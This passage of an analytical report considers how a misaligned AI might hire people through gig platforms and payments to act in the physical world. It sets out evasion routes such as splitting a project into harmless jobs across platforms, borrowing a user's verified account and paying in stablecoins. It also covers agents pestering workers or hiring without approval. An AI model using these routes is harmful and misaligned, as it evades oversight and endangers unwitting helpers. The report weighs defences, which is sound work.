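The analogy with money mules is weaker for cashing out. Fraudsters need mules to turn stolen money into money they can safely spend. An AI that already holds cryptocurrency might skip that step, but the people it hires still need money they can spend. A suspected FSB handler paid Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance, and Pavan had to travel from Denmark to Poland to change it into cash. RUSI's experts considered this conversion the most vulnerable point in the payment chain, although many of the informal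 exchange desks require little or no identification.

The largest difference is that there may be no gang behind an AI. SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) reports that in July 2026 police arrested four people and broke up a network with 67 mules and at least 800 bank accounts. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* describes the arrest of five men suspected of organising or recruiting for contract violence, one of whom had allegedly trained young recruits and supplied their weapons. Police can put informers into groups like these or persuade one member to testify against the rest, but when a misaligned AI hires people directly, there is no group to infiltrate and no member to persuade.

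Russian sabotage is the better guide here, because European police can rarely reach the handlers either. The judge in Earl's case said that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". Police have had to start with the recruits, and they have caught many without ending the campaign. But if investigators realise that a recruiter is an AI and find out where it is running, somebody may be able to switch it off, which is not possible with Russian military intelligence.

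### The step that is easiest to break

Authorities have had most success when money passes through an account in the helper's name. The organisers of the 2021 European operation said it led to 7,000 reports of fraudulent transactions and prevented €67.5 million in losses. These are their own estimates, but the mechanism is plausible because a bank can block a transfer without finding the recruiter or proving what the mule knew. The Spanish investigation began when police noticed signs of money laundering in 19 companies. Blocking accounts also hurts some innocent customers, and banks have to act quickly if half the money is gone within an hour.

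The same approach could in principle work against saboteurs. RUSI describes three who each received around $1,000 from the same broker's cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone watching that wallet could have spotted new recruits when the broker paid them. But investigators usually learn which wallets to watch only after arresting someone.

Neither the money mule cases nor the saboteur cases offer good evidence that anyone has reduced recruitment. Catching people after they act is easier, but by then they have done the damage, such as burning down a warehouse.

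Monitoring helpers' bank accounts may work less well against an AI than against a fraud gang. A mule's account attracts attention because large sums arrive from strangers and leave almost at once. If an AI agent pays a courier $40 to deliver a parcel, the payment is a wage and looks like any other.

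## Can a dangerous project be hidden by splitting it into harmless jobs?

Task splitting means dividing a project into jobs and giving them to different people, so that none of them sees the whole. One person might collect a parcel, another translate a form and a third photograph a shop front. As Krook notes, each job can look harmless to the person who takes it.

Splitting defeats any check that looks at one job at a time, because the danger lies in the combination. Even a careful moderator would have no reason to refuse the listing for the parcel, and the bank would have no reason to refuse the courier's $40. Automated screening has the same weakness. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, lists splitting among the methods attackers have used to get help from AI models. Split orders have also got past screening by makers of synthetic DNA.

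### Oak Ridge

The largest known example of task splitting was the Manhattan Project, the United States government's program to build its first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and almost none of them knew its purpose. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, most of them high school graduates, watched dials and meters on machines that enriched uranium, some of which went into the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. The women were not allowed to know what the machines were for.

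Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer who helped run the project, compared production figures and found that the women, despite knowing less, were outperforming the scientists, who kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. But the secrecy was dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge had been storing uranium in ways that could have set off a chain reaction, because nobody had explained to them how it behaved. He had to teach them some of the physics so that they could make the plant safe.

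Conditions at Oak Ridge were very favourable for hiding a project by splitting it up. The government controlled the site, vetted the workers and could dismiss anyone who talked. The workers knew they were doing secret war work and had reason to trust their employer. An AI agent that hires strangers online has none of these advantages. Oak Ridge also did not have to get past a bank or platform looking for suspicious projects. It is good evidence that people will do careful work for years without knowing what it is for, but it provides little evidence about whether outsiders would notice such a project.

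### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

An organiser can also give helpers a false purpose. On 13 February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were taking part in a prank show. Police arrested both within three days, but four North Korean suspects had already flown out of the country.

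Malaysian prosecutors charged both women with murder, which carried a mandatory death sentence. In March 2019 they dropped the charge against Aisyah, and she went free. They at first refused to drop Huong's charge, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019), but then offered her a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous weapons. She pleaded guilty on 1 April. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months in prison, counted from her arrest, and she was released that May.

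TIME called this "an inconclusive close", which seems right, because no court decided whether the women had believed the attack was a prank. The Sun Daily reports that the judge called Huong lucky to have been offered the lesser charge. He also said he had found a prima facie case, meaning there was enough evidence to require her to answer the murder charge. CCTV showed both women hurrying to separate washrooms after the attack. That could mean they knew the liquid was dangerous, although anyone with something unpleasant on her hands might want to wash it off.

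If the women were telling the truth, unwitting helpers can carry out even the violent final step of a plan. The organisers did not need to split that step into harmless parts, because the prank story made it look harmless. However, Huong told police that the men who instructed her had been travelling with the two women. An AI agent would have to make such a story convincing from a distance.

### Twelve jobs on six platforms

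If no single job reveals the project, a reviewer needs to see several jobs together. A simple example shows roughly how much it would help for platforms to pool their records.

Suppose that a project consists of twelve jobs, and that an AI agent posts each one on one of six gig platforms, chosen at random. Each platform has a reviewer who recognises the project after seeing any four of its jobs. The number of jobs X that reach a given platform then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that its reviewer sees enough is

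P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ C(12, k) (1/6)^k (5/6)^(12−k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

which comes to about 12.5%. With twelve platforms it falls to about 1.4%. A reviewer with a pooled record sees all twelve jobs, however many platforms there are.

This comparison is a little unfair to the separate platforms, because the project is exposed if any one of their reviewers recognises it. The last column of the table allows for this.

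| Number of platforms | Chance that a given platform sees at least four jobs | Chance that at least one platform does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 100% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 66% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 16% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 3% |

With six platforms, separate reviewers would expose the project about two times in three. Pooling records helps much more when there are 24 platforms. It also works fairly well when some platforms stay out. If only three of the six shared their records, their joint reviewer would still have a 93% chance of seeing at least four jobs.

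These results assume that the agent chooses platforms at random. An agent trying to avoid detection could post two jobs on each of the six platforms, so no separate reviewer would see more than two. It could also favor platforms outside the pool, so the 93% figure is optimistic.

The example also treats all jobs as equally revealing, but one strange job might be enough to arouse suspicion, while six deliveries might seem ordinary. An agent could also post some of the jobs on a local noticeboard, where no platform would record them.

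The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer knows which jobs belong together. A real pooled record would contain the twelve jobs among perhaps a million others, posted under various names. There are about 4 × 10²² ways to choose four jobs from a million, far too many for anyone to examine, so pooling is useful only if something links the jobs.

### Linking jobs and sharing records

The obvious links between jobs are the payer, the account and the destination. Someone may pay for twelve jobs from one card or cryptocurrency wallet, just as one broker paid three of the saboteurs in RUSI's study from a single wallet. The jobs may come from one customer account or from several accounts opened on the same device, or the parcels may all go to one address.

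An agent can vary some of these clues more easily than others. AISI's test showed that an AI agent can invent several identities on GitHub without being told to. Payment methods are harder to multiply if each needs a verified owner. The destination may be hardest to disguise, because the parts of a physical project usually have to end up in one place. But different firms hold these clues. The platform has the listing's text, the payment firm knows who paid, and a delivery company may be the only one that knows where everything went.

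American pharmacies have tried linking purchases on a large scale. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, can be used to make methamphetamine, so the law limits how much each customer can buy. Many states introduced electronic systems that link sales at different pharmacies and block customers who go over the limit. According to the Tennessee Comptroller (2013), drug producers got round the limits by paying other people, known as "smurfs", to buy the medicine. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the tracking systems helped enforce the limits and could help police investigate, but had not reduced the number of meth labs.

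These systems had pooled the records, but they linked purchases by buyer, so they missed smurfs who each stayed within the limit. An AI agent could evade the same kind of link by hiring a different person for every job. To detect task splitting, a platform therefore has to look for what the jobs have in common on the customer's side, because checking the workers more thoroughly won't reveal it.

Researchers have also simulated pooling in banking. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, worked with the Bank of England on Project Hertha. They created artificial data on 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and hid 2,000 money laundering schemes in it. According to the project's report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, banks that looked only at their own customers found 44% of the illicit accounts.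 With added risk scores from the payment system, which covers transfers between all the banks, they found 49%, a relative improvement of 12%. The improvement was 26% for kinds of scheme that the detection models had not been trained on. The benefit was greatest for complex schemes involving many accounts at different banks, which most resemble task splitting.

The BIS Innovation Hub's earlier *Project Aurora* reports much larger gains from joint analysis, which detected up to three times as much complex money laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80%. The results probably differ partly because the projects used different baselines. Aurora compared joint analysis with the current approach, in which each institution applies fixed rules to its own data. Hertha's banks had modern machine learning whether or not they shared data, so its figure is a better guide to what sharing itself adds.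 Aurora also covered cross-border payments, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *BIS concludes Project Aurora* (2023), and separate records may be a bigger handicap there. Both projects used artificial data, and neither tested how criminals would respond.

Hertha's models also needed confirmed past cases to learn from. Using the payment system's data alone, models trained on such cases found 39% of illicit accounts, while models that looked only for unusual patterns found 6%. Projects run by misaligned AI systems would be harder to detect because there are no confirmed cases to train on. Detection may still be possible, since the trained models found 31% of the accounts in unfamiliar kinds of scheme. But those schemes were also money laundering, and they left traces, such as large cash deposits, that paying a dozen small wages would not.

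Sharing records between platforms would reduce customers' privacy, though perhaps less than it first seems. Hertha's payment system used only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer, with codes in place of names. Platforms could also share descriptions of suspicious projects without sharing customers' records. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Nadim* is exploring a similar idea, in which banks would exchange information across borders about fraud patterns they had found in their own data.

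### Controlling an input the project needs

Some American states instead made pseudoephedrine available only by prescription. GAO found that this appeared to have contributed to a fall in meth lab incidents, although the effect on consumers was unclear. A meth producer could easily recruit people to buy the drug at pharmacies, but getting prescriptions for all of them was presumably harder.

If a project cannot succeed without a particular input, checks on that input may be enough, however the organiser splits up the rest. Nobody has to reconstruct the plan, and the checks affect fewer people than checking every job would. For a misaligned AI, the input might be rented computing power, a verified account or synthetic DNA, depending on what it is trying to do.

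Sellers of a controlled input still have to watch for split orders, as the DNA example shows. Many projects also need only ordinary materials. Someone planning to burn down a warehouse needs petrol, and no government is going to require a permit to buy it. Input controls are promising for a few kinds of harm that require rare materials, but of little use for the rest.

### Making splitting a crime

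Splitting can itself be an offence. US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers divide a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. Congress made this a crime, called structuring, in 1986. The law applies even to honestly earned money if the customer split it to avoid the report, so prosecutors don't have to find out where the money came from or what it was for.

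Prosecutors do have to prove the customer's purpose. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that they also had to prove the customer knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed this requirement the same year. The law has also caught people who were not hiding any other crime. The tax authorities seized money from small businesses because of how the businesses made their deposits, and in 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money from an illegal source or money that someone had structured to conceal another crime.

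It would be difficult to write a similar law for gig work. Structuring is easy to define because it means staying under a fixed threshold, and errands have no comparable threshold. People also split up work all the time for ordinary reasons, such as when they hire one person to cater a wedding and another to photograph it. Legislators would first have to create a specific duty, such as reporting large orders of a certain material, and could then forbid people to split orders to avoid that duty.

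Even then the law would mainly help against human criminals. If a misaligned AI split the orders on its own initiative, a court could convict only the helpers who knew enough, as in the pyramid scheme case. An accomplice who deliberately arranged the orders for the AI would probably have broken other laws already.

### What makes splitting difficult

Splitting a project also makes it more likely to go wrong. If each of twelve helpers has a 90% chance of doing the job correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all twelve succeed is only 28%. The organiser can repeat a failed job, but that takes time and leaves another record. Helpers who don't know the purpose are also less able to correct a mistake in their instructions, as the uranium at Oak Ridge illustrates. An AI agent could reduce some of these problems, because it can write detailed instructions and answer everyone's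 questions at once. It would still have to rely on what the helpers told it about the physical world.

The organiser also risks being reported by a helper. Smaller jobs look more innocent, but they require more helpers. If each helper had a 2% chance of reporting the job, the chance of at least one report would be about 22% with twelve helpers and 64% with fifty. The true rate is unknown, and a single report about a parcel may not result in any action. But workers on the same platform often discuss odd customers, and may pool their records that way without any help from the platforms.

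Some steps are hard to disguise as harmless. The men who set the London warehouse fire almost certainly knew it was arson. The organisers in Kuala Lumpur found a cover story for an attack that took seconds, but it is difficult to imagine one for arson, or for installing stolen equipment over several weeks.

The parts of a project also have to be combined. An AI agent can do this itself for digital work, so a hundred people could each write or translate a piece without seeing the rest. Physical parts need someone to assemble them. That person sees far more of the project than someone who delivered a single parcel, and would be the hardest helper to hide the project from.

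## What can gig platforms check, and what gets past the checks?

A gig platform can check the worker, the client and the task. If an AI agent hires a courier to collect a parcel, a worker check confirms the courier's identity and may also look for a criminal record. A client check establishes who owns the account that placed the order. In a task check, staff or software read the listing and decide whether to allow it.

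A misaligned AI that hires people would be the client, so the client check matters most here. Several large platforms check clients less strictly than they check workers.

### Workers show a passport, clients give a phone number

Everyone who registers as a worker on Taskrabbit must pass an identity check, according to the company's *Identity Verification Process*. Its terms of service (Taskrabbit, 2024) also allow criminal background checks on workers. Clients promise in the terms to use their legal name, but that would not have stopped the testers who gave GPT-4 a login in the name of "Mary Brown". The terms also let a client authorise someone else to book and direct a task, as long as the client takes responsibility for what that person does. This clause was presumably meant for relatives and assistants, but a user who gives an AI agent their login creates much the same arrangement, and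 the platform may never find out.

Similarly, Fiverr routinely asks freelancers for a government identity document, but its *Verify your identity* warns that Fiverr cannot guarantee that they are who they claim to be. Clients activate an account with a code sent by email, according to its *Setting up your client profile*. New clients who register with an email address must also verify a phone number when they first try to contact another user, according to its *Phone verification*.

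Upwork has stricter rules for clients. It may ask them for a government identity document, a selfie or video meeting, a phone number and confirmation of their location. But it asks only when it selects a client for verification. The client then has seven days to comply before Upwork may put the account on hold, which is longer than many errands take.

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a marketplace for small online tasks. Clients registered with an email and a mailing address and linked an Amazon cloud account, according to AWS. The site's *Participation Agreement* lets the company demand more information to verify identity. The site closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *FAQs*, so an AI agent would now need an existing customer's account.

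Platforms probably check workers more than clients because clients let workers into their homes, while a platform mainly needs a client's payment to go through. But workers also have reasons to want clients checked. Help Net Security's *Who's on the other end?* describes a survey of American gig workers by the credit bureau TransUnion, in which 34% said a customer had defrauded them. Those who had experienced fraud or abuse wanted platforms to verify customers' identities and delivery addresses. Client checks would therefore be useful even if no misaligned AI ever hired a gig worker.

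Gig platforms commonly have rules about tasks, but they enforce them in different ways. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* forbids people to request or perform illegal or unreasonably risky tasks. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* asks users to report bad listings through a link, and the company can then block the transaction or suspend the account. Toloka's *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* require clients who collect data to name the real organisation behind the work and its purpose. An AI agent could lie about both, but a reviewer can at least look up the company name. Terac's *Opportunity Policy* says that software evaluates every listing automatically. These are the companies' own descriptions of their rules, and they don't show how many harmful jobs get through.

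### What clients asked for on RentAHuman

The best evidence about task checks comes from RentAHuman, the platform built for AI agents to hire people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch. Each researcher separately marked every listing as relevant to security or not. They then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse and settled disagreements by discussion.

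| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create Gmail and Google Voice accounts, with up to 100 workers |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews and daily meetings under someone else's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with up to 500 workers |
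| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with a one-time passcode |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link and pass its identity check |

The median price across all the listings is $25, excluding two joke listings priced at around a million dollars. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives $25 per worker as the median price of this abuse.

Some of these jobs would clearly help a misaligned AI. One client offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Another listing was for a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person.

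However, the researchers counted a broad range of tasks as relevant to security, including the Pepsi errand in Barcelona. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance listings came from a single automated system that had people make phone calls and report the answers. A call to a library could be a rehearsal for something worse, but most people would not consider it abuse.

The abuse is also not new. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. They found a share of between 12% and 17% on RentAHuman, depending on which of their figures one uses.

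### How good were the seven rules?

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules and applied them to the same 303 listings. Five rules look for language about creating accounts, sharing passwords, getting round login codes, impersonating someone or following social media accounts. One flags listings that move contact or payment off the platform, for example to Telegram. The last flags listings that offer many openings at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, and the researchers counted 51 of them as abusive.

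This is a weak test of the rules, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings. They say this order prevents circularity, but it only keeps the rules from influencing most of the labels. The labels could still influence the rules, since anyone who has just read 51 abusive listings can write rules that catch those 51. The rules also influenced two of the labels, because the researchers re-examined two borderline listings that the rules had flagged and then counted them as relevant. A proper test would use listings from a later month that the researchers had not seen when they wrote the rules.

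The paper's counts of abusive listings also don't match. The six classes add up to 35 listings, and probably only 33 separate ones, because two listings belonged to two classes each, yet the rules supposedly caught 51. The rule about many places at low pay accounts for 34 of these, but at most 30 of the classified listings could have triggered it, because the impersonation and login-code jobs in the table offered one place each. The test must therefore have counted some listings as abusive that belonged to none of the six classes, and the paper does not explain why.

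There is a similar problem with the agreement between the two researchers. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for their decisions about security relevance. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of listings on which they agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. They disagreed on 24 of 303 listings, so p_o is 0.921. If each of them marked about 51 listings as relevant, p_e and kappa are both about 0.72. With 24 disagreements, kappa can't exceed 0.84, however the labels are distributed. A kappa of 0.72 is decent agreement, but the boundary between harmless and abusive jobs was less clear than the paper suggests.

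The low number of false positives depends partly on how common abuse was. Suppose the rules caught every abusive listing and wrongly flagged one harmless listing in 252, as they did here. If only one listing in 1,000 were abusive, they would flag 100 abusive and about 400 harmless listings out of every 100,000. Most flags would be wrong, although a person could still review all 500.

The larger weakness for our purposes is that the rules mainly detect bulk fraud. An AI agent that hires one person at a normal wage to collect a parcel would trigger none of them. The researchers acknowledge that a careful client could also rephrase a request or split a large listing into small ones. Screening for the crudest abuse is still worthwhile, because it costs little and RentAHuman apparently wasn't doing it. Listings that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for their full duration.

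### How many of the clients were AI agents?

Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) came through what the paper calls programmatic channels. Clients posted 52 of these with API keys, which let any program use the site, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The other 204 came through the ordinary website, where either a person or software operating a browser could have posted them.

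The 99 listings came from 28 accounts or keys, and the five most active posted about half of them. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. This is good evidence of automation, but a person could have written a script that did this. In one listing, the client offered a 3D modeller $90 to design a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." An AI agent may well have written this, but a person may also have written it as a joke.

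The paper describes misaligned agents on the site as "partially observed", but its evidence is thin. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently an AI coding assistant, posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without its user's knowledge. Hiring a designer without the user's approval might be misaligned, but nobody has established that approval was missing. The clearest abuse, such as account fraud, came at least partly from people who intended it.

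RentAHuman's own records listed the client as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels. A label telling workers that an AI is hiring would need better data.

### Plenty of workers, little work

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to get hired on RentAHuman in February 2026. Ars Technica republished his account as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and The Decoder summarises it in *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, so he started applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting place while he was in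 a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job had turned out to be advertising for AI startups.

The marketplace data suggest that Rogers's experience was typical. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, and clients had filled between 1% and 2.5% of them (the paper's figures conflict). The median listing had 29 applications. A misaligned AI with money would therefore have had plenty of applicants. Adi's persistence also shows that an agent can pester a worker with no downside for itself.

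A misaligned AI might not even need money for small favours. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no hired worker on record. If a client gets the work done during the application stage, there is no payment for a bank to notice.

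RentAHuman has since joined the startup investor Y Combinator's spring 2026 batch, with a team of three, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*. The company now mentions collecting data for robotics firms and working with an AI-managed laundromat. In a July 2026 JURIST commentary, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer reports that the platform claimed over 776,000 sign-ups and that payments went through ordinary cards and bank transfers.

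The move from stablecoins to cards and bank transfers may matter more than any screening rule, because it brings in firms that already verify their customers. The lawyer also found during registration that jobs were not available in his country, so the platform can refuse workers by country. Neither account mentions an identity check on clients, though neither was written to describe one. The site's moderation may have changed since the February findings, but three people cannot read every listing on a busy marketplace.

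### Rented accounts

Strict worker checks have created a market in accounts that have already passed them. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in accounts at Outlier, a company that pays people to help train AI models. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so a worker in Kenya has a reason to want a Spanish or Canadian account.

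A man using the name Felix asked one reporter, who was posing as a Spanish resident, for his address and phone number. Felix then began to register an account through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from someone's home. Outlier texted the reporter to request an upload of his identity document, and the reporter stopped there. If he had continued, Outlier would have verified a real resident's real document, and Felix would have had the account.

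Other traders offered to share the earnings, and one Kenyan worker said that the Canadian owner of an account gave him 50%. Cheating is also common in this market. The reporters paid $100 for an account, but the seller then demanded another $50 and never delivered the account. Felix may also be exaggerating when he claims to get ten new accounts a day. Outlier does catch some of the trading, since one trader complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why.

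In the TransUnion survey, about a quarter of gig workers said they had rented out their own account, and nearly half said they had rented or sold one or knew of others who had. TransUnion sells identity checks, so it has an interest in finding a problem. But people rarely have a reason to claim falsely that they broke their platform's rules, and the true figure could well be higher.

Platforms can make it harder to rent accounts by repeating identity checks during the work. Uber announced that from 29 April 2024 its staff might approach Uber Eats couriers at restaurants and, with their consent, spend up to four minutes verifying their identity. Because couriers have to turn up in person, this check would catch one using someone else's account, but it would not reveal that the customer was an AI. For online work, a platform can ask for a new selfie, but the account's owner can take it and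 then let someone else continue the work.

An AI agent could use a rented worker account to earn money and a rented client account to hire people. The evidence above is about worker accounts. Client accounts are probably worth less to traders now, because anyone can open one with an email address and a phone number. If platforms started to verify clients properly, a similar market in client accounts would probably appear.

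### North Korean IT workers and their American helpers

North Korea has earned money by using borrowed identities on a larger scale to place IT workers in remote jobs at American companies. The worker applies under an American's name. A facilitator in the United States receives the employer's laptop, keeps it running at home and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees logins from an American address. The facilitator may also receive the salary, take a share and pass on the rest.

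The US Justice Department has prosecuted several facilitators. Christina Chapman kept dozens of such laptops at her home in Arizona. The scheme ran for about three years, involved 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran Upworksell, a website where overseas workers could buy or rent identities and accounts on freelance platforms. He received a five-year prison sentence in February 2026.

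Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong's case is the most worrying for identity checks, because he used his own identity. Vong, who lived in Maryland, got jobs at 13 American companies and let someone in China do the work. He showed one employer his genuine driving licence and passport in a video interview. The companies paid more than $970,000 for his supposed work between 2021 and 2024. In December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

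An AI agent could take the remote worker's place in this arrangement. A person could pass the interview and identity check, then hand the login to the agent. Mehta and Deshkumar's impersonation listings show that people will apply for similar work. The most explicit listing was for a native English speaker to represent a profile in interviews and daily team communications, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". A related listing drew 72 applications.

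The facilitator doesn't have to know who is really doing the work. Someone who lends out their name for a share of the salary has good reason not to ask, so the role suits a wilfully blind helper. This arrangement also gives a misaligned AI more access than an errand would, since an employee's login can open up a company's code and internal messages. Employers could make unannounced video calls or require staff to collect laptops in person, but Vong could have passed both checks.

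The analogy with North Korea has limits. North Korea has trained staff who manage many false identities over several years, but its schemes still depend on people who can talk to one another and be arrested. An AI agent could do the technical work faster than a person and hold many jobs at once, but each job would still need a name and a bank account. Facilitators who supply several names and accounts are scarcer than couriers, and they leave records with every employer.

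### Which check stops which helper?

Checking workers does almost nothing to protect someone who helps a misaligned AI unwittingly. He will pass the check, and a clean criminal record makes him a better choice for the job. A check on the client or the task could protect him, since he has no way to investigate either himself.

Wilfully blind helpers have more to fear from a worker check, because it links their real name to the job. This may deter some of them, though it did not deter Vong. With a task check, the platform could also warn a worker that a listing resembled known fraud and ask for confirmation. Anyone who then carried on could hardly claim later to have suspected nothing.

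All three checks are weak against sympathetic and committed helpers. A helper can open a client account in their own name, pass every identity check and post jobs for the AI in harmless language. They may not need a platform if the AI can ask them directly for what it wants.

Client checks are most useful against a misaligned AI that has nobody to pass them on its behalf. If every client had to show a passport and a live face, such an AI could no longer hire couriers with just an email address and a phone number. But an agent using its user's verified account would still pass, and this may be the most likely route for a misaligned AI. The platform could then contact the verified user, who could withdraw the agent's login after learning what it was doing.

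A single verified client account can also hire hundreds of workers, as the listing with 500 places shows. One person who lends an account could therefore give a misaligned AI hundreds of unwitting helpers. Mehta and Deshkumar propose limiting how fast each account can post and requiring human approval for jobs above certain risk thresholds. An agent that controls the account might approve its own jobs, so the approval would have to come through a channel it does not control, such as a phone call to the verified owner. If platforms also limited hiring per account, the AI would need to borrow many accounts to recruit on a large scale.

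## What can payment firms and cloud providers check?

An AI agent that hires a courier has to pay them, and an AI system that has escaped its developer needs somewhere to run. Either will have to deal with payment firms or cloud providers, directly or through a helper. Banks must follow detailed legal rules for identifying their customers, while cloud providers in most countries decide for themselves how to identify theirs.

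### Paying a courier $40

Suppose the agent owes the courier $40 and pays by bank transfer. In the United States, a bank must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for them, and then verify enough of this to be reasonably sure who they are. The agent has no documents, so the account it uses must belong to a person or a company. But neither the agent's bank nor the courier's has to find out who typed the payment instruction. A person can therefore give the agent access to the banking system by opening an account and handing over the login, as a money mule does for a fraudster.

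A bank may notice that software is operating an account, but this will be a weaker sign of misuse as more honest customers use agents. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, the banking consultant Gorelov warns that fraud systems look for departures from normal human behaviour, so constant automated transfers could make them less accurate. He thinks that anti-money-laundering law might require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. That would help against an agent using a stolen login, but an agent with a willing account holder would simply be linked to that person. Gorelov also notes that US banks may not be liable for losses caused by a customer's authorised agent, which gives them less reason to look closely.

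If the agent pays by card, the bank that issued the card has verified the cardholder, but the gig platform learns only that the card is valid. Investigators can get the name from the bank later. A helper can lend the agent a card just by reading out the number, and shops sell prepaid cards for small sums, often without asking for identification. The courier receives the money from the platform's payment firm, which normally checks workers before it pays them.

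A stablecoin payment can be made without any check on the payer. A cryptocurrency wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys that any program can generate, and no firm has to verify the owners of two wallets before coins move between them. An agent that buys stablecoins with dollars will normally need an account at an exchange, which asks for identification. An agent that earns its coins, or gets them from a sympathiser, avoids that check. The courier will probably have to show identification when changing the coins into cash. The courier may then be the only person anyone has identified, and perhaps knows nothing about the project.

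Governments have partly closed this gap. International standards require exchanges to send the customer's name with a transfer, but if the coins go to a private wallet, there is no firm at the other end to check who owns it. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze the coins in a wallet once they know which wallet to freeze, and the GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires American issuers to be able to do so.

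### "Know your agent"

Card networks have begun designing a separate check on the agent, which they call "know your agent" after "know your customer". They mainly want to help merchants tell a customer's shopping agent from a malicious bot.

Visa announced its version, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. A Visa-approved agent attaches a digital signature to its messages to a merchant. It signs with a secret key, and the merchant checks the signature with a matching public key from a directory that Visa runs, according to an explainer by the payments company Eco. A valid signature shows that the message came from an approved agent and that nobody has altered it. The merchant can also verify that a user gave the agent permission to act, according to the Visa documentation. The protocol does not transfer money. The agent pays with a token that stands in for the user's card number, as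 Visa's *From bot to buyer* explains, so a verified cardholder is still behind the payment.

Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 to record what the user authorised. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for passwordless login, describes it as a tamper-resistant record that combines the user's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The user must confirm their intent biometrically, such as with a fingerprint, before the agent can complete a purchase. The specification is still a draft, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*.

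A record of the user's instructions is the part of these schemes most relevant to misalignment, because it could reveal that an agent has exceeded those instructions. If a user authorised an agent to spend $5 on a Pepsi, a $60 payment for help with a login code would not match. But in Krook's pyramid scheme example, the user's instruction was to make lots of money, which almost any payment would fit. A helper who wants the AI to succeed can also approve whatever it asks for, even if approval requires a fingerprint.

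The Chinese-founded payments company Ant International published a third protocol in April 2026. It certifies what an agent may do and gives the agent a trust rating, which determines how much it can do on its own. The protocol can also handle payments as small as a millionth of a dollar between agents. No person could approve these one by one, so any human check has to happen when somebody sets the limits.

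In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced plans to work on a common framework for AI agents (Ant International, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, the framework would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, and the networks would share certification requirements and keep monitoring agents after approval. This is still mostly a plan. *Gemeinsame Prüfregeln für Shopping-Agenten angekündigt*, published by etailment, reports that the companies gave no technical specification, timetable or certifying body, and that the work covers payments in Singapore.

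An agent that does not enrol can still try to buy things. Visa says merchants can either block such agents and lose sales, or accept them and the risks they bring. The agent can also pose as a human customer by filling in the checkout form with a card number. None of the three protocols prevents this, and a misaligned agent has more reason to do it than an honest one.

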